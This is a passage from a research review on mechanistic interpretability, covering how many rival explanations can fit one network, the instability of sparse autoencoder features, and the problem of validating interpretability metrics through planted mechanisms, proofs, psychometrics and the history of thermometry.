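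The penalties generally reduced the correlation between the numbers in the noisy representation that the network uses during training, as intended. But in the noise-free version that researchers use afterwards, correlation generally rose as the penalty grew stronger. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the metrics don't always agree on which representations are disentangled.

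The theorem is about learning from data alone. Someone interpreting a trained network also has its weights and can change its activations, and these experiments might rule out the rival explanations.

### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this on networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". An interpretation must state which gates the network uses and which neurons compute them. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they answer the same question by the same method but name different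 algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

One common strategy is to look for a circuit that by itself reproduces the network's output, and then work out what its neurons do. In the XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the output perfectly. Together they had 45,543 consistent interpretations as logic gates, an average of about 536 per circuit.

A single neuron can have several readings because someone must decide which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1.3 when both are true. If "on" means above 0.2, the neuron computes "or". If it means above 1, the neuron computes "and". Either reading is acceptable as long as the later neurons can be read consistently with it.

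The opposite strategy is to start with an algorithm and search for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when an experimenter changes them. Méloux and colleagues tried this with only two of the 56 XOR algorithms on their list. They found 159 mappings with a perfect score, and both algorithms had some.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single one out. The number of explanations fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once, although there was no clear further drop after four gates. Training may therefore affect how many explanations fit a network.

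XOR has only four input combinations, so the tests rule out few competing interpretations, even with some noise added to the inputs. A richer task might rule out many more, but Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They concede that large language models may not have this problem, but think anyone who believes that should show why it would disappear.

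### Why the mapping needs limits

Researchers can also require more of an explanation than the right output. In causal abstraction, an algorithm explains a network only if interventions on the two have matching effects. For example, a language model should continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A simple algorithm finds the order of the names, then uses it to pick the right one. To test whether a model does this, researchers run it on two sentences, copy the activations that supposedly store the order from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which it does.

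The order may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply a reversible change of coordinates, called an alignment map, before making the swap, and reverse it afterwards. Most work uses only linear maps, such as rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that performs the task. Their theorem makes these further assumptions:

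- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses the information about which input the network received.
- In every layer, some activations would produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, suitably arranged, to match the algorithm's steps.

Because each input produces distinct activations, the map can act as a large lookup table from activations to the values the algorithm would have at that step. After the swap, the reverse map can turn the new values into activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output. The map can therefore implement the algorithm itself, regardless of what the network was computing.

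Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. With linear maps, the 410-million-parameter model came close to perfect alignment only once it was fully trained.

A map that works as a lookup table should fail on inputs it hasn't seen. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were absent from the sentences used to fit the map. Testing on new kinds of input therefore helps rule out such maps, but it doesn't determine how complicated a map to allow, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide. Allowing only linear maps avoids the trivial result by assuming something about how networks store information. Locatello and colleagues' theorem likewise implies that assumptions are needed.

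### Training a sparse autoencoder twice

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers study the problem in real language models. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs on networks that solve physics equations, points out that infinitely many dictionaries can do equally well on reconstruction and sparsity. To check whether training settles on one answer, researchers can train an SAE twice on the same data with different seeds and count how many directions, or features, appear both times. This doesn't quite test Hadamard's third condition, because the data don't change.

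Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one SAE with its best counterpart in another trained on the same data. For each feature, an SAE has one direction that detects it and another that rebuilds the activation from it. They counted a feature as shared if both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the same counterpart, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of 32,768 features in the small language model Pythia 160M and 30% of about 131,000 features in the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs on the small model, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these had high automated interpretability scores, so a high score doesn't mean a second run would find the feature again.

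The overlap depends on the method. Longer training raised it and larger dictionaries lowered it. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with an older design found that over 90% of features were shared. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers report how stable features are across seeds, along with reconstruction loss.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more encouraging results. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and matched features by a looser rule that compares only the rebuilding directions. On average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. Many features appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group appeared in almost none. The unstable features mostly respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the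 reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

The unstable features span largely the same space across runs, even though the individual directions don't recur. Two maps of the same field can differ in this way, if one uses axes pointing north and east and the other uses axes pointing north-east and north-west. For this part of a model, the region of activation space in use is therefore stable, but the way to divide it into concepts is not.

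Changing the training data comes closer to testing stability in Hadamard's sense. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on activations from 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2% of the features in an SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. These figures show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its features settle. They don't show that the problem is unstable in Hadamard's sense, which concerns small changes in the data, because even the 50-million-token SAE used only a tenth of the reference's data. Automated interpretability scores didn't reliably rise with more data, and sometimes fell.

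Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features of the two SAEs converge as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that all the best possible SAEs have the same features, so it does not establish uniqueness.

Even if every training run produced the same features, researchers would still have to choose the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features. Some features in the larger SAEs were missing from the smaller ones. Others were finer versions of the smaller SAEs' features, or combinations of them. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have a feature for each combination and activate only "blue square". The sparsity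 penalty favours the larger dictionary, although "blue" and "square" seem more basic. In GPT-2, Leask and colleagues broke down a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They call the choice of size subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes and keep whichever suits the task.

### Adding a preference among solutions

Mathematicians usually solve ill-posed problems by adding a preference among the solutions, a method called regularisation. If two numbers must add up to 10 and we want the smallest sum of squares, the only answer is 5 and 5. For the unstable pair of equations, we can minimise the squared errors plus a small penalty, 0.001 · (x² + y²). The answer is then about x = 1 and y = 1, whether the second total is 2 or 2.001.

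The new problem is stable, but the preference for smaller numbers replaced the exact solution for a total of 2 (x = 2, y = 0) with a different answer that fits almost as well. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether smaller numbers are more likely to be right, and we can't determine that from the equations.

If many explanations fit a network equally well, the interpretability metric determines which one is selected. This can make the selected explanation unique and stable without making it correct. A high score on the metric is then not evidence that the explanation is correct, because the same metric was used to select it.

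Parameter decomposition, which Sharkey and colleagues discuss, is an attempt to state a good preference explicitly. It splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into components that should each correspond to one mechanism. The components should be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original weights. They should be minimal, so that the network needs as few of them as possible to process any one input. And each should be simple, for instance by reading and writing few independent directions. In outline:

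minimise ‖θ − ΣPᵢ‖² + α · (components used per input) + β · (complexity of the components used)

where θ stands for the network's weights, the Pᵢ are the components, and α and β set how much the last two demands count.

Consider a layer that receives two numbers and passes both on unchanged, and suppose that in the data only one of them is ever nonzero at a time. Here are three ways to decompose it:

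- One component copies both numbers. It is faithful, and each input uses just one component, but that component does two jobs.
- One component copies the first number and another copies the second. Together they are faithful, both are simple, and each input uses only one.
- One component handles the sum of the two numbers and another handles their difference. They add up to the same weights and are just as simple, but every input uses both.

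The objective selects the decomposition with a separate component for each number. Faithfulness alone would have allowed all three, and infinitely many others. The selection also depends on the data. If both numbers vary freely, a decomposition with one component per number and one with components for the sum and difference both use two components on almost every input, so the objective no longer distinguishes them. The values of α and β then determine whether either is preferred to the single component. An advantage over SAEs is that the components must account for all of the weights, so the explanation can't leave out part of the network. But someone still has to decide what counts as simple and how strongly to favor simplicity.

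### One reader and one purpose

Critics doubt that there is a single right preference, because "interpretability" refers to several goals. This would explain the lack of consensus that Doshi-Velez and Kim found. A doctor may want to know whether to trust one diagnosis, an engineer which part of the model to repair, and a regulator whether the model uses race. An explanation that helps one of them may be useless to the others. On this view, the best interpretation of a network depends on what a person needs to know.

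Defenders answer that someone can specify what an interpretation is for. Barbiero and colleagues, for instance, define interpretability relative to a particular user. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position in which an explanation only needs to serve a stated goal, such as predicting or controlling the model. They illustrate it with a dispute about a method for finding causal alignments. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate dormant pathways and so give a false picture of how the model works. Defenders of the method replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still let people predict and manipulate the model.

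Fixing the reader and the purpose alone doesn't make the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues held the goal and the method fixed and still found thousands of explanations. But for some purposes the differences don't matter. Someone who only wants to predict the XOR network's output can use any of the 45,543 explanations, since they all give the same predictions. An engineer who wants to know which neurons are safe to remove can't treat them as interchangeable, because the circuits include different neurons.

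The defenders' claim therefore holds if every explanation that passes the tests leads to the same answers to the questions this reader will ask. This condition is weaker than uniqueness, and researchers can check it by collecting rival explanations and comparing the answers. It is hardest to check when the reader wants to predict behaviour in untested situations, because explanations that match on every tested input may differ there.

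Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a stronger position, that a network has a correct explanation regardless of who is reading it. They call this explanation, which is the network's own internal computation, its ur-explanation. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so producing the same outputs isn't enough. They also draw on work in the philosophy of science that treats understanding a set of observations as having a shorter description from which one could reproduce or predict them. A zip file is also a shorter description, but reading it would help hardly anyone understand the original document, so they conclude that a good explanation must compress in a way that helps people understand.

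This account gives a clear sense in which a plausible story about a network can be false, but it is less clear that it picks out one readable explanation. Matching an explanation's steps to activations requires a translation between the two, and Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation is unrestricted, any algorithm for the task can be made to match. Only the network itself matches in every detail. Any shorter explanation leaves something out, and what it can leave out depends on what the reader wants to know.

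Physics has a similar case in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues cite. The two describe the world in terms of different basic quantities, but they have been proven to agree on every prediction, so physicists can safely use whichever makes a problem easier. There is usually no such proof for two interpretations of a network that pass the same tests.

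## Theory: does every metric need another metric to check it?

When many explanations fit a network, researchers need a metric to choose among them, and the choice is only as good as the metric. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ask why researchers who trust a metric invent explanation methods and then score them, instead of searching directly for the explanation with the highest score.

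### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

Zhou and Shah studied feature attribution, which explains one prediction by ranking the parts of the input, such as the words of a sentence, by how much they contributed to it. Nobody knows the true contributions, so researchers delete words and watch how the prediction changes. Let x be a sentence of L words, and let f(x) be the probability the model gives to the class it predicts for x. The two most widely used metrics are comprehensiveness (κ) and sufficiency (σ):

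κ = 1/(L+1) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without its l top-ranked words)]

σ = 1/(L+1) · Σ [f(x) − f(the l top-ranked words alone)]

Both sums run over l = 0, 1, …, L. If the ranking is good, κ is large because deleting the top words quickly lowers the probability, and σ is small because the top words alone quickly restore it. Zhou and Shah therefore combine the two as Δ = κ − σ, where higher is better.

For the sentence "a great film", a model might give "positive" a probability of 0.9 if the word "great" is present and 0.5 if it isn't. If an explanation ranks "great" first, deleting the top one, two or three words lowers the probability by 0.4 each time, so κ = (0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.3. Keeping only the top l words lowers the probability by 0.4 when l = 0 and doesn't change it otherwise, so σ = 0.4/4 = 0.1 and Δ = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the explanation ranks "great" last, Δ is −0.2.

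Three words have only six possible orders, but 19 words, the average length in Zhou and Shah's data, have about 10^17. Zhou and Shah therefore used beam search, which builds a ranking one word at a time. It tries every word in first place, then every remaining word in second place, and so on. After each step it keeps only the 100 partial rankings with the best Δ. Partial rankings can be scored because each term of Δ depends only on the words already ranked. The search can miss the maximum, since it may discard a ranking that starts with a low Δ but would have ended with the highest.

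On sentences from film reviews, the rankings it found had an average Δ of 0.720. LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to the predictions for altered versions of the input, averaged 0.649. SHAP, which averages a word's contribution over combinations of the other words, scored 0.578, and random rankings scored 0.006. Keeping only one partial ranking at each step gave 0.697 in less than a tenth of the time LIME took.

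The search may have exploited quirks of Δ without finding the words that matter, which would be an example of Goodhart's law. Zhou and Shah scored the same rankings on four other metrics. The search did best on the share of words one must delete to reverse the decision, with 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME. Deleting only the top word reversed 25.0% of decisions, slightly below the best method's 26.4%. The search came third on a metric that compares the ranking with the effect of deleting each word separately. Zhou and Shah also shuffled the rankings with random noise to check whether the high scores depended on a fragile order. The search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods on some metrics, but it kept its lead on comprehensiveness, the main component of Δ.

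On the fourth metric, random rankings beat every real method. This metric adds words from least to most important and rewards a steady rise in the probability of the model's prediction. By convention, words that count against the prediction rank lowest, so with a good explanation the metric adds them first and the probability dips before it rises. Adding words in random order produces a steadier rise. Zhou and Shah concluded that the metric was broken, and they didn't need a better metric to show this because no sensible metric would score random rankings above real explanations.

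They found at most slight overfitting, but the evidence is narrow. It comes mainly from one classifier, and all these metrics rest on the same principle, that changing an important word should change the prediction. The search also only ordered about 19 words while the model stayed fixed. Training can adjust millions of parameters, so it has far more ways to exploit a flaw in a metric.

### Every explainer defines a metric

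Zhou and Shah call a metric solvable when someone can search for the explanation that maximises it. Each such metric defines an explainer, namely the one that always returns the best-scoring explanation. The reverse also holds. Any explainer d defines a metric

m(x, e) = −‖e − d(x)‖

which scores an explanation e by how close it is to the one that d gives for the same input. Nothing can score above zero, and d always scores exactly zero. Even an explainer that assigns importance by alphabetical order is perfect by the metric built from it.

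Researchers sometimes use such pairs without noticing. The occlusion method defines a word's importance as how much deleting that word alone changes the prediction. One of Zhou and Shah's metrics is the correlation between a ranking and those same changes, so occlusion scores a perfect 1.000. But if a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either word may not change the prediction because the other remains. Occlusion then rates both words as unimportant and still scores 1.000.

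A high score therefore can't validate an explainer without independent reason to trust the metric, and it can't validate the metric without independent reason to trust the explainer, even if that explainer is respected.

### How the regress arises

Suppose a designer wants people to understand a model and has a cheap metric A, such as the number of active connections.

1. A high score on A is evidence of understanding only if A tracks understanding.
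2. To find out, the designer compares A with another metric B on a range of models.
3. If they agree, this supports A only to the extent that B tracks understanding.
4. Checking B requires a metric C, and so on.

Wherever the chain of checks stops, the last metric is unchecked. Checking two metrics, A and B, against each other shows only that they are consistent. If the designer then trains on A, they need to compare A and B again on the new models, where the two may disagree.

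In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) encountered this problem with SAEs and similar stand-ins for a language model's activations. They wanted the main features to stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence. They measured the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after rephrasing, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means no features in common. For SAEs on GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym could reduce the overlap to 0.37, averaged over the layers.

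But a stand-in that activates the same 20 features for every input would get a perfect overlap of 1, whatever the model was doing. The overlap is informative only if the stand-in is faithful, so Ladner and Althoff added a second check. For a region of activations around a sentence and its paraphrases, they compute a bound δ on how much any number in the SAE's reconstruction can differ from the original. Retraining one GPT-2 SAE to lower this bound reduced it by about 90%.

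Even then, only two or three of the 20 features were certain to survive rephrasing. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-word paraphrases. The second check made this interpretation of the first more reasonable. But their definition counts a stand-in as faithful when δ is "sufficiently small", so someone still has to judge what is small enough. A small δ also doesn't establish that the descriptions attached to the features are right.

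Asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't end the regress, because they judge it against their own expectations of the model. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, calls this a vicious cycle. People expect a classifier of cats and dogs to rely on the animal's appearance, so they mark an explanation as wrong if it highlights something else. But the classifier may be using something else, and revealing this is one of the main reasons to want an explanation. Zhou and Shah mention that a skin cancer detector might rely on the marks surgeons draw on the skin. A faithful explanation of that detector would surprise a doctor, while an unfaithful one that highlighted the mole would look correct, so training on the doctor's approval would favor the unfaithful one.

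One of Zhou and Shah's own checks has this weakness. They compared each method's rankings with people's ratings of how positive or negative each word is, and their search method came second to LIME. As they acknowledge, this is evidence about faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the words that people rate as strongly positive or negative.

Four less circular ways to end the chain of checks remain: planting a known mechanism in a model, measuring success at a further task, proving a claim about the model, and relying on agreement among metrics with different flaws.

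### Planting the answer

If researchers build a model around a known mechanism, they can check whether an explanation finds it. Zhou and Shah randomly relabelled film reviews, then inserted a word such as "excellent" or "awful" to match each new label. Since the rest of the review no longer predicts the label, a model that does well must be using the inserted word, and an explanation can be scored on whether it identifies that word. Nobody can search for explanations that maximise this score, because the explainer has no access to the answer, just as a classifier has no access to the correct labels during testing.

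The search, LIME and occlusion always ranked the inserted words at the top. Zhou and Shah then planted a subtler signal by changing common words throughout the review, for example to "in" for one label and "on" for the other. The search put these words in 60% of the top places they should have filled, LIME in 63% and SHAP in 65%. Deleting words from such a review doesn't turn it into a review of the other class, so Δ is a poor guide here. A metric can therefore be reliable for one mechanism but not for another.

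Researchers can plant only mechanisms they have thought of, and a model trained on ordinary data may use others. An explanation may also be unable to express the planted mechanism. When Zhou and Shah marked only the positive reviews, a model could recognise a negative one by the absence of a mark, but a ranking of the words in a sentence can't include a word that isn't there.

Methods for locating circuits are somewhat easier to check, because researchers can construct a network's weights so that they know its circuit exactly. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) calls benchmarks built from such networks the clearest established source of ground truth for locating circuits. These benchmarks can show that a method recovers the right parts of constructed networks. Researchers must still assume that it does so in networks nobody designed, and audits of models with planted behaviours test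 that assumption only for those behaviours.

Ghidini proposes to get ground truth by defining an explanation as a specific quantity, such as the expected change in a model's output when someone shuffles the values of one input. Its true value is known exactly in simulated data, so anyone can measure an estimate's error there. But the definition doesn't settle whether this is the right quantity to estimate, and Ghidini notes that one can define importance in endlessly many ways. She also concedes that a good explanation should arguably be useful, which is harder to measure and may require people.

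### Success at a further task

Zhou and Shah would judge explanations by "demonstrable utility", meaning that people do measurably better at something worthwhile with the explanation than without it. If a hospital wants to catch detectors that rely on surgeons' marks, it can count how many its engineers catch with and without the explanations. That count needs no further metric to check it, because catching such detectors is what the hospital wanted.

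The regress stops only for that task. An explanation that reveals a reliance on surgeons' marks may not help predict how the detector handles a rare skin condition, and treating success at the first task as evidence about the second makes that success a proxy again. Engineers may also succeed because any explanation makes them slow down and look harder, in which case a false one would help too. A fair experiment therefore needs a group that receives misleading explanations.

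Zhou and Shah cite research that casts doubt on whether existing explanations help people find misleading correlations in the data, audit fairness or make better decisions. These doubts don't count against the standard, which can be right even if existing methods fail it. But applying it requires studies with people, which are too slow to run inside a training loop.

### Proof

A person or program can validate a proof by checking its steps, without needing a second proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) turns explanations into proofs that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy.

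They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network had one layer with a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight each input position gets. They found that the head gave each number roughly 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, then copied the number with the most weight to the output. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

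There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by trying them all. This takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of the network. An explanation of the network allows a shorter proof that covers many inputs at once. Suppose that, for a group of inputs, the explained part of the network gives the correct answer a lead of 10 points, and the unexplained parts can take away at most 3. The network's answer is then right for every input in the group. If the unexplained parts could take away 12, the proof has to count the whole group as wrong, even if they never take away that much in practice.

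The table gives the average guarantee for three of the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the regularities found in the head's weighting and copying | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The method assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so a false explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be stronger for models where the proof's simplification of the attention head was more accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity.

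Unlike any statistical proxy, a valid proof also resists Goodhart's law. If it proves that a model's accuracy is at least 95% on the inputs it covers, that is true however hard the model was trained to meet that bound.

But the theorem is about accuracy, and the designer wanted understanding. A proof that tries every input gives the strongest guarantee but no insight, so a strong guarantee is a sign of understanding only when the proof is also short. That link between shortness and understanding is a hypothesis. To support it, Gross and colleagues compared proof length with another metric, the number of free parameters that each explanation leaves to be filled in by observation. A proof needs no further metric to check the claim it proves, but it does need one when someone uses it to measure something else.

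The other limitation is size, because worst-case assumptions accumulate from one component to the next. If each of ten layers can double an error, an error of 0.001 at the start may grow to about 1 by the end, and the proof must allow for this even if the errors nearly always cancel. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise, and it made some guarantees worthless in their small networks.

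*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to avoid writing each proof by hand by starting from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is like an SAE but uses one dictionary to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The resulting bounds are informative within a single layer, but for a whole model they are too loose to guarantee anything. They are loose largely because several features can act on the same neuron, so the paper adds a penalty for this to the crosscoder's training loss. The penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of the features' total effect on a neuron from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. With a stronger penalty, however, the crosscoder preserved only half as much of the model's performance in one layer as it did with no penalty. The penalty is derived from the proof but is not itself a proof, so Goodhart's law can still apply to it.

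Other recent work proves narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits that provably agree with the full network over a whole region of inputs, but it depends on verification software that can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Ladner and Althoff's bounds apply to small but real language models, and treat each layer separately. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* adds that such proofs certify how a model or circuit behaves but don't single out one correct circuit.

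### Psychological tests

Psychologists had the same problem decades earlier. Nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so a test of either has no unquestioned standard to match. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe the "infinite frustration" of relating every standard to a more ultimate one. They propose validating a test against a theory of the quality it measures, which predicts what other observations the test should and shouldn't correlate with.

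In their made-up example, test X correlates with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. X may measure anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with loss of mental efficiency during electric shocks and 0.68 with another anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. A theory of anxiety accounts for the whole pattern, even though none of these measures is the correct standard for anxiety.

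Researchers could test an interpretability metric in the same way. It should rise when people get better at predicting a model and fall when someone scrambles the model's weights. It should not depend on how fluent the explanation is, because a metric that tracked fluency would be measuring persuasiveness.

Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching, which resembles training on a metric. When coaching raises pupils' test scores, the test still measures something real if their schoolwork also improves, but it is a poor measure of their intellectual functioning if only the scores rise. A designer who trains a model with an interpretability term should therefore check whether held-out metrics and people's performance improve along with the trained metric.

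A drawback of their method is that the evidence supports the test and the theory together, so a failed prediction may have several possible causes. A proposed interpretation of a test is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". Someone who rejects the theory can't accept the validation either. This is a serious problem for interpretability, where Doshi-Velez and Kim found little consensus on what the term means.

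### Thermometers without a correct thermometer

The history of measuring temperature is more encouraging, because people greatly improved their instruments without ever having a correct one to copy. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, reconstructs this history in a book summarised in the NYU lecture notes *Inventing Temperature*.

Early thermometers relied on the expansion of a liquid, and their readings depended on which liquid they used. Even when thermometers were all marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, one with alcohol read 44 and one with water read 26 when one with mercury read 50. To know which was right, a scientist had to know how each liquid expands with temperature, and measuring that required a correct thermometer.

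In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometer liquids by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. Critics disputed this, and nobody could check it without a thermometer they already trusted.

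In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test at high temperatures because the glass also expands. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0 and one made of crystal read 360.5. Two air thermometers filled to quite different pressures stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees, so Regnault recommended air thermometers.

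Testing for this kind of agreement can rule out a thermometer but can't prove that one is right. Thermometers stuck at 20 degrees agree perfectly with each other, much as Ladner and Althoff's hypothetical stand-in activates the same features for every input. If two types of thermometer had both passed Regnault's test but disagreed with each other, the test couldn't have shown which was right. NYU's notes on a later chapter report Chang's view that the rival standards for the very high temperatures in pottery kilns were each poorly established, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

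Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers, to correct for air in the connecting tubes. This was acceptable because there was little air and mercury was accurate enough at those temperatures. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that he had no final proof, and that someone had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast describes it, researchers start from "an imperfect position" and use their results to correct it. Cronbach and Meehl use the same history. People first accepted thermometers because they roughly matched the feeling of warmth, then came to trust them over that feeling, and eventually explained why they work with a theory of moving molecules.

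Philosophers disagree about whether this process gives us knowledge of the world. Some conclude that measurements can only cohere with one another, while Isaac argues in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that successful measurement gives limited but true knowledge of stable points in the world. On either view, a measure can improve without an infinite chain of checks.

Interpretability differs from temperature in two ways that make the process harder. First, Regnault assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time, so he could treat disagreement between readings as error. But a model may be easy for an engineer to understand and hard for a doctor, so two interpretability metrics can disagree and both be right. Second, training changes a model to improve its score on the metric, which has no equivalent in measuring temperature.

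### How many metrics are enough

A made-up example can quantify the value of agreement among metrics. Suppose a designer has 100 trained models whose true interpretability follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The designer sees only each model's score on a metric, which equals its true interpretability plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance v, and picks the model with the highest score.

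The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The scores have variance 1 + v, so the top score is about 2.51 · √(1 + v). On average, only a fraction 1/(1 + v) of a high score is quality and the rest is luck. Multiplying the two gives the expected true quality of the chosen model:

expected gain = 2.51/√(1 + v)

Choosing at random would give a gain of 0. With one metric whose error is as large as the variation in quality (v = 1), the gain is 1.77. Averaging two metrics with independent errors of this size reduces v to 1/2, averaging three reduces it to 1/3, and so on. If half of each metric's error variance is common to all of them, averaging can remove only the other half.

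| Metrics averaged | Independent errors | Half the error variance in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 2.01 |
| Limit | 2.51 | 2.05 |

If the metrics' errors are independent, each new metric helps less than the one before, but the gain approaches the maximum possible with these 100 models. If the metrics share half their error, the gain levels off at 2.05, so any number of them helps no more than two independent metrics would.

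The designer can't tell these cases apart by how well the metrics agree. In this example, two metrics with independent errors correlate at 0.5, while two that share half their error variance correlate at 0.75, even though the second pair is less useful. To find out how much of the agreement is shared error, the designer needs evidence from outside the set of metrics, such as a planted mechanism or success at a real task.

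The calculation also assumes that very large errors are as rare as they are under a bell curve. A Cauchy distribution has a similar shape in the middle but much heavier tails. If the errors follow that distribution instead, about one in 100 is above 30, while true quality hardly ever exceeds 3. The model with the top score is then nearly always the one with the largest error, so its true quality is close to average, and the expected gain falls from 1.77 to about 0.06.

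Averaging doesn't help here, because the average of any number of independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single one. Averaging a thousand metrics would still give a gain of about 0.06. Taking the median score would work much better, since one very large error can't move a median far, but it also fails if the metrics tend to go wrong on the same models.

When errors are heavy-tailed, choosing from more models reduces the gain. With 1,000 models, the gain drops to about 0.006 under Cauchy errors, while under normal errors it rises to 2.29. Training in effect compares far more than 1,000 models, and it moves towards whatever raises the score.

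Many interpretability metrics have a maximum value, so their errors can't be this large, but a rare flaw can have a similar effect. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of getting a perfect score through a loophole unrelated to its quality. The chance that at least one of the 100 models has the loophole and wins is then 63%, which reduces the expected gain from 1.77 to about 0.65.

Depending on the metrics' errors, therefore, the gain in true quality from adding more of them may level off near the best available model, level off well below it, or never begin. When shared error makes it level off early, adding a metric with different flaws helps. In the example where the metrics have half their error in common, adding one metric with an equally large but independent error, and giving it half the combined weight of the others, raises the gain from 2.05 to 2.17, which is more than any number of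 additional metrics of the old kind could achieve.

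## Tests of interpretability metrics

Metrics meant to measure the same thing can give contradictory results. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) compared methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction. The same method ranked highest on one measure of faithfulness and lowest on another.

A metric is valid if it measures the intended quality and reliable if it gives consistent results. To check validity, researchers need correct explanations to compare with, which they don't have for an ordinary network. They can check reliability without correct explanations. MetaQuantus, a framework by Hedström and colleagues, does this by altering the images or the network's parameters. The metric's score should hardly change when the alteration is too small to change the predicted class, but should change a lot when the alteration is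 disruptive. A metric can pass both tests and still be invalid. For example, a count of highlighted pixels might pass, although it doesn't measure whether those pixels matter to the network.

### An audit of SAEBench

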